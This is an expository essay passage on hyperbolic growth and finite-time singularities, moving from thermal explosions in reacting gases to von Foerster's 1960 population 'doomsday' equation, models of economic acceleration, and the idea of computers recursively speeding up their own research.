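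The threshold exists only if the reaction is sensitive enough to temperature. The factor e^θ is an approximation for small temperature rises. With the full Arrhenius law, Semenov's balance condition has no maximum when E is less than 4RT₀, so the steady temperature rises smoothly as cooling gets slower, without a jump. In the example, E is 36 times RT₀, so the threshold is sharp.

### Why a larger vessel explodes

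The heating time doesn't depend on the size of the vessel, because every cubic centimetre of gas produces heat at the same rate wherever it is. But a larger vessel takes longer to cool. A sphere with twice the radius holds eight times as much heat at the same temperature. It has four times the wall area, but the temperature falls half as steeply towards the wall, so heat flows out only twice as fast and cooling takes four times as long.

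In a sphere with a radius of 3 cm, the gas in the example has a cooling time of 22.5 seconds, so δ is 2.25 and the gas doesn't explode. In a 6 cm sphere, the cooling time is 90 seconds and δ is 9, so the same gas at the same temperature explodes. Hotter walls can also cause an explosion because they shorten the heating time. Making the walls 14°C hotter shrinks the critical radius from 3.6 cm to about 2.3 cm, so the gas in the 3 cm sphere explodes too.

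This is also why stacks of batteries can be more dangerous than single ones. *Equation-Informed Time Reparameterization for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Belokas and Rekatsinas, 2026) cites an analysis of lithium-ion cells in which the critical ambient temperature was 165.5°C for one cell and 153°C for a stack of four.

Since only the ratio matters, even a very slow reaction can run away if cooling is slower. Many bulk chemicals and agricultural products heat themselves in storage, and Cocchi's *Numerical Study of Frank-Kamenetskii Critical Parameter Dependence on Geometry and Boundary Conditions* applies the theory to them. In a typical organic material, with a diffusivity of about 0.1 square millimetres a second, heat takes nearly four months to escape from the middle of a layer two metres thick. A reaction that needs three months to warm the material by one step would be hard to notice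 in a laboratory sample, but it could set such a layer on fire.

The slowest step in cooling determines how fast the gas loses heat. In *The Thermal Explosion Revisited*, Barenblatt, Bell and Crutchfield calculated the effect of insulating part of a cylinder's wall. When they divided the wall into 256 sections and insulated all but a narrow strip of each, only 0.2% of the wall conducted heat, but the critical radius fell by just 4%. Most of the delay comes from heat crossing the gas, and the detour to the nearest strip adds little. The same amount of insulation in one continuous piece would reduce the critical radius much more, because heat from the insulated side would have to travel much farther to escape.

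In a real vessel, hot gas also rises and carries heat to the walls. *Effects of natural convection on thermal explosion in a closed vessel* (Liu, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) added a third timescale for this motion, which made it possible to separate its cooling effect from that of conduction. At ordinary pressure the gas in the 3.6 cm sphere would circulate noticeably, so the true critical radius would be larger than the table shows.

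Extra flow does not always help. In simulations that Cartwright describes, cold fluid pumped into the top of a spherical reactor met the hot fluid rising inside it and left a nearly still region near the centre, which heated up until it exploded. Guo and Gordon prove that in a two-dimensional vessel of any shape except a disk, some gentle circulating flow raises the threshold when it runs in one direction and lowers it when it runs in the other.

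### The induction time

The threshold determines whether the gas explodes. The time before the explosion, or induction time, is easiest to calculate when the heat has no time to escape. Without the cooling term, and with time measured in heating times, the equation is

dθ/dt = e^θ.

Dividing by e^θ and integrating from θ = 0 gives

1 − e^(−θ) = t, and therefore θ = −ln(1 − t).

The temperature becomes infinite at t = 1, after one heating time. The reaction rate, e^θ, equals 1/(1 − t), so it follows the hyperbolic law, while the temperature rises only as the logarithm of the rate. The numbers below are for the gas with a heating time of 10 seconds.

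| Seconds elapsed | Temperature rise | Reaction rate (initial rate = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0°C | 1 |
| 5 | 10°C | 2 |
| 9 | 32°C | 10 |
| 9.9 | 64°C | 100 |
| 9.99 | 96°C | 1,000 |
| 10 | infinite | infinite |

Halfway to the explosion the gas is only 10°C warmer, less than the rise in a vessel that is just below the threshold and will never explode. Someone watching a thermometer would need to know the cooling time, or see the warming speed up, to tell the two apart.

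Cooling delays the explosion, especially near the threshold. If t_c/t_h in Semenov's model is 1% above its critical value, heating barely exceeds cooling when θ is near 1, so the temperature rises slowly there. The explosion then takes about 15 heating times instead of one. The delay grows roughly as one over the square root of the excess, so reducing the excess to 0.01% makes it about ten times longer. A reactor just above k = 1 is slow for a similar reason. Semenov reported that his theory could predict the delay, even when it lasted several minutes or hours.

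### How fuel removes the singularity

Under the full Arrhenius law, the reaction rate has an upper limit, so the temperature would stay finite at any given time even with unlimited fuel. In the example, though, that limit is nearly 5 quadrillion times the initial rate, and the reaction runs out of fuel long before reaching it.

Whether we can ignore the loss of fuel depends on how much heat the fuel contains. Suppose that burning all of it would warm the gas by 1,400°C, or 100 steps of 14°C. If no heat escapes, each step uses 1% of the fuel. After 9.99 seconds the gas has warmed by about seven steps and still has 93% of its fuel. The simple equation is therefore accurate for almost the whole wait, but fails completely in the last hundredth of a second.

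A simpler equation shows the ending more clearly. Boros (2026), in *Front-pinned spectral collocation for the flame problem and related ignition problems*, studies

dy/dt = y²(1 − y),

where y can stand for the fraction of fuel already turned into a product that speeds up the reaction. The factor y² is the feedback, and 1 − y is the remaining fuel. Without the second factor, this is the standard equation for hyperbolic growth. The table compares the two, starting from y = 0.01.

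| Time | y if the fuel never runs out | y if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | infinite | 0.28 |
| 105 | – | 0.83 |
| 110 | – | 0.998 |

The singularity gives a good estimate of when the jump happens, since y passes one half at time 102.6. It doesn't show where the jump ends, because that depends on the amount of fuel, which the shorter equation leaves out. Boros also solved the heating problem with the full Arrhenius law and a limited fuel supply. In the mildest of his five cases, the reaction was fastest, at about 3,000 times its starting rate, when the temperature had completed 71% of its rise. It then slowed as the remaining fuel burned.

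A growth equation can't show which omitted process will take over before its singularity. This is true for a gas and for the population equation that reached infinity in November 2026. The date of the singularity is a good forecast only if the omitted process stays negligible until shortly before that date.

Near the threshold, a gas can burn too much of its fuel to explode. A gas 1% above the threshold, with enough fuel for 100 steps, would burn roughly 40% of it during the wait of 15 heating times. But if the reaction rate is proportional to the remaining fuel, losing just 1% of the fuel cancels the excess and the explosion never happens, even though the equation that ignores fuel use gives a definite time for it. The true threshold is therefore slightly higher than 0.37, and Cartwright includes the time the reaction takes to use up its fuel as a fourth timescale, alongside those for heating,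 conduction and convection.

The date is also sensitive to the starting point. In Boros's equation, if y starts at 0.000001, the jump comes after about a million time units and lasts only a few. Raising the starting value by 1% brings the jump forward by about 10,000 units. Someone who knew the starting value to within 1% could predict the date to within 1%, but that error would be thousands of times longer than the jump.

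### Why chemists could predict the explosion

Like Fermi, chemists could measure what they needed in advance. They could find the rate law at temperatures where the reaction was slow and harmless, and measure separately how fast the vessel lost heat. Semenov said they could use these two measurements to calculate the ignition temperature at different pressures. His group and then researchers in other countries tested the calculations in many experiments.

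The activation energy also stays the same between trials, and during a trial if the reaction mechanism doesn't change, so the last molecules of fuel are no harder to burn than the first. Chemists know how much fuel there is because they put it in the vessel. If a prediction fails, they can fill another vessel and try again.

Even so, the theory is better at some predictions than others. Tyler and Henderson (1987) heated layers of sodium dithionite, a powder that can ignite by itself, in depths from 5 to 40 millimetres. They measured the reaction rate and heat output independently, so they could test the theory without fitting it to the ignitions. The theory was a useful guide for extending results from one depth to another, but it agreed poorly with the measured critical value of δ, partly because heat loss at the cold surface varied with depth. A few ignition tests on small samples may therefore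 give a better forecast for a large pile than a calculation from the chemistry alone.

The prediction also depends on having the right feedback loop. In 1926 and 1927 Semenov's group found that some gases ignite even if the walls remove all the heat, so comparing only the heating and cooling times would wrongly suggest that these gases are safe. Their reaction produces free radicals, very reactive fragments of molecules that can each create several more. The gas ignites if the radicals branch faster than they disappear, for example by sticking to the walls, so the threshold is a multiplication factor of 1, as in a nuclear reactor. Phosphorus vapour just below this threshold can sit in contact with oxygen for days with no sign of a reaction. Adding a little oxygen, using a slightly larger vessel or removing a thin wire that had been absorbing radicals can then set it off. Semenov compared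 the wires to the control rods of a reactor.

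## The population equation that reached infinity in November 2026

In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted world population to a growth equation with a finite-time singularity, like the one for a self-heating gas. The population in their equation reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year. The equation did not account for people having fewer children as they grew richer, which began to matter about sixty years earlier.

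### A curve through 24 estimates

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who studied self-regulating systems, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They started from the usual equation for population growth, d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, where *N* is the population and *a* is the yearly number of births minus deaths per person. If *a* is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists often assume that *a* decreases as *N* rises, because crowded animals such as fruit flies compete for food, and the population then levels off.

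Von Foerster's group proposed the opposite for people. People can communicate and form coalitions against hunger and other dangers, so a larger population might keep its members alive better than a small one. They let a rise with a power of N, which leads to

N = K/(t₀ − t)^m.

With m = 1 this is the ordinary hyperbolic law. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the three constants that fitted best:

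- t₀, the date of the singularity, was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years.
- K was 179 billion, give or take 14 billion.
- m was 0.990, give or take 0.009.

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because m is so close to 1, the curve's annual growth rate is nearly proportional to the population, and rises by about 0.56 percentage points with each extra billion people.

The predicted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, says the exact day was a joke. The estimate had an error of 5.5 years, far too large to predict a particular day. One day before the singularity, the formula gives 62 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each. This crowding explains the paper's best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren would not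 starve but would be "squeezed to death". In the draft, which MacEachern found in von Foerster's archived papers and describes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, they choked instead.

Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would literally become infinite. The paper's practical conclusion was that society should control its population with a "peoplo-stat", which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

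The paper also estimates how accurately people in earlier centuries could have forecast the date. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper puts its own error at about ten years. These figures show how precisely the data determine the date if the law holds until then, but they are not evidence that it will hold.

### The demographers' reply

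Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The demographer Ansley Coale wrote in 1961 that most of his colleagues took the paper for a joke and that its theory could not survive scrutiny. According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, von Foerster and his coauthors replied that fertility and mortality might be enough to explain a fruit fly population but not a human one, and suggested that Coale ask a physicist to explain the equations. MacEachern writes that von Foerster also drafted a withering rebuttal to another letter, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke.

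Critics objected that the formula had no supporting model and was suspiciously simple, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025). The complaint was fair, because the formula ignores the limits on births and deaths. The highest national birth rates on record are around 55 per 1,000 people a year, so even if nobody died, a population could hardly grow by more than 5.5% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from 2009 onwards, with a doubling time of nine years. It therefore had to fail at least 17 years before November 2026, whatever happened to food or fertility.

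Some of the alternatives had done worse, though. The biologist Raymond Pearl and others had fitted curves that level off at a fixed carrying capacity. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* points out that the population passed each of their ceilings without pausing. In 1960, a curve with no ceiling described past population better than these curves did.

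### The formula against the count

The table sets the formula beside the United Nations' present estimates for the same years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations (billions) | Error of the formula | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −8% | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −12% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6% | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +12% | 3.7% |
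| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +55% | 5.9% |

For more than thirty years, the formula underestimated the world's population. In *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, the demographer Keyfitz (1977) wrote in 1976 that the world was just passing 4 billion people, a number the formula doesn't reach until 1980. The formula matched the actual population around 1993, then increasingly overestimated it. In 2022, when the population reached 8 billion, the formula gave 37 billion.

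According to SciTechDaily, the equation gave better projections than most demographers did in the 1970s and 1980s. That advantage did not last to the end of the century. A 1958 United Nations projection, based on assumptions about births and deaths, put the population in 2000 at about 6.3 billion, within 2% of the actual figure.

Growth rates showed the formula failing earlier than population totals did. Between 1960 and 1975 the population grew by about 2.0% a year, faster than the formula's 1.7%. Between 1975 and 1990 it grew by 1.8% a year, while the formula needed 2.3%. On totals alone, the forecast would have seemed to be doing well for another fifteen years, because the population was using up the lead over the formula it had built in the 1960s. This may be why papers date the failure so differently. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*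 (2012) puts the start of the divergence in the 1960s, *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) dates the switch from accelerating to slowing growth to about 1970, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says the gap became evident from the late 1970s.

Yakovenko tested the law by plotting 1/N against time, which should give a straight line down to zero, as in Fermi's search for the critical layer. With current data, the line is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000 and would reach zero in 2030 if extended, a few years after the 2026 date predicted in 1960. After 2000, the points bend away from that line.

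The law fit two or three centuries of population data well and then stopped working. Yakovenko proposes a replacement curve in which the reciprocal of population stays just above zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. The United Nations count is already slightly higher than that, although he used World Bank totals, which run a little lower. His curve shares the original's weakness of describing the shape of the data without including the births and deaths that produce it.

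The date was also less certain than an error of 5.5 years suggests, because a modest change in the exponent moves it by twenty years. Yakovenko cites a fit by Johansen and Sornette to data up to 2000, in which they obtained exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 by setting the singularity at 2030, 2040 and 2050 respectively.

### People, ideas and food

Von Foerster's group had only a loose notion of why growth should speed up. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. A new plough design can serve a million farmers as well as a hundred, so each person in a large population benefits as much from an idea as each person in a small one, and the large population has more people to come up with ideas.

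The mathematics takes a few lines. Let P be the population and A the level of technology, and suppose output is

Y = AP^α.

The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before. Income per person is then AP^(α−1). Kremer assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that whenever income rises above some subsistence level s, the population grows until income is back at s. This gives

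P^(1−α) = A/s.

If α is 2/3, P is proportional to A³, and a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting 3% more people. Suppose also that every person has the same small chance of a useful idea, so that technology grows at the rate gP. The population then grows three times as fast as technology:

dP/dt = 3gP².

This is the hyperbolic law. It has one factor of P because a larger population has more children at any given growth rate, and a second because a larger population has more inventors. If the number of inventors had stayed constant while the rest of the population grew, growth would have been exponential.

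The loop can still accelerate growth even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose technology grows at the rate gP/A^β, where a larger β means that difficulty rises faster. Since P grows as A³, the growth rate of technology varies as A^(3−β), so growth accelerates as long as β is below 3. With a constant population, the rate varies as A^(−β) and falls for any positive β.

Kremer checked the theory against population estimates going back a million years, and found growth rates roughly proportional to population until recent decades. For a test that did not depend on the shape of one curve, he compared five regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived around 1500, and they had. The Old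 World was the most densely populated and had the most advanced technology, the Americas came next with cities and farming, Australia and Tasmania had hunter-gatherers, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out long before. This is good evidence that population matters to technology, but five regions can't establish the exact power in the growth equation, and they also differed in their crops and animals.

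### How the loop opened

Kremer's loop works only if every link holds, and the link from income to population broke. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first, as food supply, sanitation and medicine improve. Birth rates stay high for a while, so the population surges. Then birth rates fall too. The surge helps explain why world population ran ahead of von Foerster's formula in the 1960s, and the fall in births explains why growth then slowed.

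According to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*, the world population's growth rate peaked at 2.3% in 1963 and is now about 0.9%, with 132 million births and 63 million deaths a year. If the growth rate were still proportional to population, as in the 1960 fit, today's population of 8.3 billion would be growing by about 4.6% a year.

Population growth can be described as a chain process in which the multiplication factor k is the number of daughters per woman who survive to have children of their own. The generation time is the average age at which women give birth, about 28 years. Women had four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 today, according to the United Nations figures in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). With the child mortality of the 1970s, k was roughly 1.6, and ln(1.6)/28 gives growth of 1.7% a year, close to the actual rate. Now k is about 1, but the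 population still grows because the large generations born when fertility was higher are having their own children.

It may already be below 1. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think humanity has probably fallen below replacement fertility for the first time. Their model, fitted to data from 236 countries and territories since 1950, splits fertility into a worldwide component and a separate trend for each place. Of the separate trends, 219 were negative, and none was levelling off. The recent fall was concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women, and none of the usual explanations can account for this pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have no children.

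*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports a forecast that the population will peak in 2056, about thirty years before the United Nations expects it to peak at 10.3 billion. The difference matters little for the feedback loop, because higher income does not bring back faster population growth in either forecast.

Only the decline in fertility did much to slow population growth worldwide, according to *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*. Political violence, poverty and disease hardly slowed it. People had expected something other than falling fertility to stop the growth. A research reactor's pulse ends in a similar way, when heat lowers k while nearly all the uranium is still there. The birth rate is now slightly less than half of its 1960 level, which is close to the remedy von Foerster proposed.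 It fell without a worldwide peoplo-stat, because billions of couples had fewer children, mostly for their own reasons.

### Steps or a curve

Since the Industrial Revolution, people have turned much of their technological progress into higher incomes instead of more children. Economists who want to know whether growth will speed up again therefore look at total world output rather than population alone, and they interpret its history in two different ways.

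In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson modeled two million years of estimated output as a series of three periods of exponential growth.

| Period | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Within each period the doubling time is constant, and growth speeds up only when a new way of producing things takes over. If another change sped up growth as much as earlier ones did, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson took the pattern as weak evidence that such a period might begin within a century.

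"Weakly" is the right word because the table contains only two transitions. The 6.3-year doubling time for industry also belongs to a mode that the world economy has not fully reached. It implies growth of almost 12% a year, which the world as a whole has never sustained. Recent growth of about 3% a year doubles output in 23 years.

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single continuous law to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, the growth rate tends to rise roughly in proportion to output to the power 0.55, and random shocks push the economy above or below its expected path. A plague or a lucky century can therefore have lasting effects, and the model produces a range of possible forecasts. In the median simulation, output reaches infinity in 2047.

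*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* supports an exponent of about that size. It finds that world output between the years 1 and 1973 followed a curve proportional to 1/(t₀ − t)², which is steeper than a simple hyperbola. On this curve, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.5.

The median explosion date of 2047 is much less solid. Without the shocks, an economy that follows a law of this form and is growing at the rate r reaches infinity in 1/(0.55r) years. To get there by 2047, 28 years after the last data point, the world economy would have had to be growing at 6.5% in 2019. It was growing at just under 3%, which would put the explosion more than sixty years away. The median therefore relies on the economy returning to a trend that it had been falling behind for decades.

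Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable, not as a literal forecast. He still thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the result, and he considered AI the most likely route to another economic explosion. When the model includes natural resources that production can deplete, output can also collapse. He thought output might spike, plunge or follow a more complicated path in between.

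The two readings differ most about the last half-century. Hanson considers steady growth normal within a period and of little use in predicting when the next period will begin. Roodman's model can explain the slowdown only as a run of bad shocks. Neither reading includes the fall in fertility, which explains the slowdown better than bad luck does.

### Numbers that nobody counted

Both readings depend on population estimates for times when nobody took a world census. For one million BCE, Kremer's series starts at 125,000 people and von Foerster's formula gives about 200,000, which is a good match, but no one can check either number.

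The figures for more recent periods have problems too. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives 95 million people, while Yakovenko's curve, fitted to newer reconstructions, gives about 190 million. Estimates of ancient output are even less certain, because historians typically multiply an uncertain population by an assumed income per person.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made this a central objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the figures for pre-modern times are too unreliable to show that growth sped up smoothly for thousands of years. The data do clearly show a large acceleration around the Industrial Revolution, but one such event is a weak basis for a law.

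Yakovenko's results partly support him. A single hyperbola does not fit the last 12,000 years. Growth was close to exponential until about 3000 BCE, with a doubling time of roughly 1,900 years. It then accelerated slowly until around 1693, when the number of people added each year jumped about fourfold as the population switched to a steeper curve. Yakovenko attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This looks more like Hanson's steps than one smooth law, although the slow acceleration between 3000 BCE and 1700 doesn't fit the constant doubling times Hanson uses. If the older figures are as poor as Garfinkel believes, fitting curves to them can't show which pattern is right.

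### Whether growth will speed up again

Von Foerster's 1960 forecast was an advance, numerical test of the argument that growth will accelerate again because it has accelerated for millennia. The trend had about two thousand years of data behind it, but population stopped following it within two decades. The long record did not prevent this, because one link in the feedback loop could change in a generation.

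Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has made the best case for expecting acceleration anyway. In *Hyperbolic growth* (2017), he argued that steady exponential growth is the historical exception. The world economy has grown at a roughly constant rate for some decades, but over the thousands of years before that its growth sped up. Someone who expects 3% a year for the next few centuries is therefore also extrapolating, and from a shorter record. Christiano has a point, because steady growth needs as much explaining as acceleration, and its persistence over one lifetime doesn't explain it.

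The reply is that the decades since 1960 differ from the millennia before them in a way that directly affects growth. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes a singularity that people cancelled when they stopped turning extra output into extra children. The introduction on the SSC Podcast (2019) credits most of the post's good ideas to a conversation with Christiano, so the two sides hold fairly similar views. Both accept that growth accelerated while the loop was closed, but they disagree about how likely it is to close again.

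The long record is therefore evidence that growth may accelerate as it did before if output can once more produce more researchers. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* calculates that a return to the old regime could bring a singularity as early as 2053. If output can't produce more researchers, growth slows in Kremer's own equation, given a constant population and ideas that get harder to find. We can't tell from the record which of these will happen, because it contains no earlier period in which this feedback stopped and then resumed.

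A replacement for population growth would have to come up with new ideas, and people would have to be able to use the output from those ideas to make more of it. Factory machinery met only the second condition, because it increased what each worker could make without adding inventors. Hiring more researchers meets the first, but only for a while. About one person in a thousand now works in research, so with a constant population that share could double at most ten times before everyone was a researcher.

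The supply would also have to grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of research. In Kremer's loop, it grew as the cube of technology, so growth could accelerate for any β below 3. If a replacement grew only in proportion to technology, growth could accelerate only if β were below 1.

AI systems that can do research are the obvious candidate, because money can buy more computers to run them. They would also shorten the generation time, which Kremer's equation leaves out. A new human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate, while a trained AI system can be copied as soon as a computer is free to run it.

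## Computers that help design faster computers

The computers that would run such AI researchers keep improving, and engineers use each generation to design the next. From 1971 to about 2010, the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) that fit on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. The doublings did not come sooner as engineers got better computers, so growth stayed close to exponential. Several writers have worked out what might happen if computers did all of the research instead of only helping with it.

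### Doublings that take half as long each time

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the simplest version of the argument. Suppose that computers do all the research and take 2 years to double their own speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so growth is hyperbolic and the speed becomes infinite after four years. The later doublings would be absurdly short. The tenth would take about 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes, including the time to design, manufacture and install the new chips.

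The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), though his version has a growing number of artificial researchers instead of faster ones. Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, assumed that the price of computing halved every four years. He thought that once someone had built a machine with human problem-solving ability, it would take about ten years to make ten thousand copies. These would match the whole community of computer scientists, so the price would halve every two years instead of every four.

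Let c be the size of the community, people and machines together, as a multiple of the human one. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on machines. His equations are

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where A is ln(2)/4, so that people alone would halve the price every four years. Money buys machines, the machines make computing cheaper, and the same money then buys more machines. Combining the equations gives

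dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² term eventually makes the growth hyperbolic. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the human community, and c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget, this takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. In the 11-year case, the community takes more than five years to double but later grows from ten times its original size to a hundred times in about a year.

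Solomonoff didn't believe the infinity would occur. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper, since until then it had done so only because of radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec examined how weak the feedback between knowledge and computer speed could be and still produce a singularity. He first assumed that speed rises exponentially with knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed. This is the equation for a self-heating gas that loses no heat, with knowledge in place of temperature. He considered the exponential assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge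 obsolete. The model still produced a singularity when speed rose only as the square of knowledge. When speed was simply proportional to knowledge, progress became exponential.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, gave a more precise boundary between growth with a singularity and growth without one. If the speed of a computer, x, grows at the rate x(1 + ln x), it rises as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. Squaring the factor in brackets makes the speed become infinite at a finite date.

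The same boundary applies to a series of computer generations. The table assumes that the first generation takes 2 years and that each later one takes less time in proportion to its speed.

| Speed of successive generations | Time for 10 generations | Time for 1,000 | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8… | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1, 4, 9, 16… | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
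| 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33… | 13.5 years | 22 years | 22 years |
| 1, 2, 3, 4… | 5.9 years | 15 years | infinite |

Speeds therefore only have to rise slightly faster than in proportion to the generation number. A steady gain of 10% per generation, rather than a doubling, is enough. The demanding assumption is that every part of the cycle gets faster, without limit.

### Intel engineers with computers from the future

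In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky argued that Moore's law does not already include this feedback, even though chip engineers use computers. He compared the engineers to someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest. The bond raises the person's income once, but the income compounds only if the person uses the interest to buy more bonds.

To test how strong the feedback was, Yudkowsky imagined changing the computers used by engineers at the chip maker Intel. He guessed that the next doubling would take 19 months instead of 18 if they had to work with computers from 1998, and 17 months if they received sealed computers from 2018 that they could use but not copy. He didn't think computing power limited Intel's research much, because he expected the company to spend far more on salaries and factories than on computers.

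He then imagined engineers who were themselves software running on Intel's chips. If they received chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would work, and make progress, 64 times as fast. A technical obstacle that would have taken them ten years to overcome would take eight weeks. Yudkowsky called this scenario unrealistic and meant it only as an illustration. It assumes that factories, robots and customers would speed up along with the engineers, so that no physical step would slow them down.

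A reader called Jed replied in detail to Yudkowsky's guess about the real Intel. Jed had worked there and had run an AI laboratory in process engineering, the part of the company that develops manufacturing methods. He wrote that more computing power did lead to faster progress, and that the effect wasn't small. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal paths allow, and engineers find these paths with physical simulations. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Yudkowsky had suggested that Intel could make up for old computers by using more of them, but Jed said that few people could write software that ran well on many processors at once.

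Jed estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster, but this applied only to designing chips. Fitting more transistors on a chip required making them smaller, which took many physical experiments that faster computers wouldn't shorten much. Jed's rough estimate therefore assumed, conservatively, that extra computing power would not speed up process development at all.

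Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't known how heavily chip design depended on simulation. His reason for expecting weak feedback was wrong, but his guess of 17 to 19 months could still have been about right for the number of transistors on a chip, if process development limited how fast that number grew.

Other readers questioned the test itself. Tim Tyler argued that it missed most of the feedback, because Intel's chips also help people elsewhere who write the software and build the equipment that Intel uses. Hanson pointed out that several factors in a loop can reinforce one another without making growth accelerate. In Jed's account, for example, design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, so the harder designs had used up the extra computing power.

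### What it cost to keep Moore's law going

One reader wondered how much of Moore's law was due to the growing number of people working on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) answer this question in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of semiconductor companies and their equipment suppliers by the wage of highly skilled workers. This "effective number of researchers" doesn't rise just because salaries do.

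The number of researchers grew more than 18-fold between the early 1970s and the end of the period, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries and products, and within individual firms.

*Equitable Growth's Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added tens of millions of times as many transistors as the first, and it's hardly surprising that it took more people. The objection to the word is fair, and it also challenges the habit of treating exponential growth as normal, but it doesn't affect the measurement. Researchers running on chips would speed up by the same proportion as the chips, so the right measure for this feedback loop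 is the research effort needed for a proportional improvement.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) later challenged the evidence from the wider economy in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that the average number of patents per unit of research input was rising. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this link was fairly steady, but the growth left over after accounting for patents declined. An article in Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at turning inventions into productivity because innovative firms struggle to gain market share.

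This is a serious problem for the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere, but it matters less for chips. A patent can cover a large advance or a trivial one, whereas a transistor count directly measures what the engineers achieved, regardless of how well the market later uses it.

### Faster researchers and harder problems

The economist Charles Jones, a co-author of the 2020 study, has an equation that shows what these figures imply for computers that do research. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes it, apart from a constant, as

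growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β),

where A is the level of technology and R is the number of researchers. It contains two brakes:

- **Duplicated effort (λ).** If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, for example because two teams try the same idea. With λ = 0.5, doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41%.
- **Harder ideas (β).** This is the same β as in Kremer's loop. With β = 0.2, each doubling of chip density slows the same researchers by 13%.

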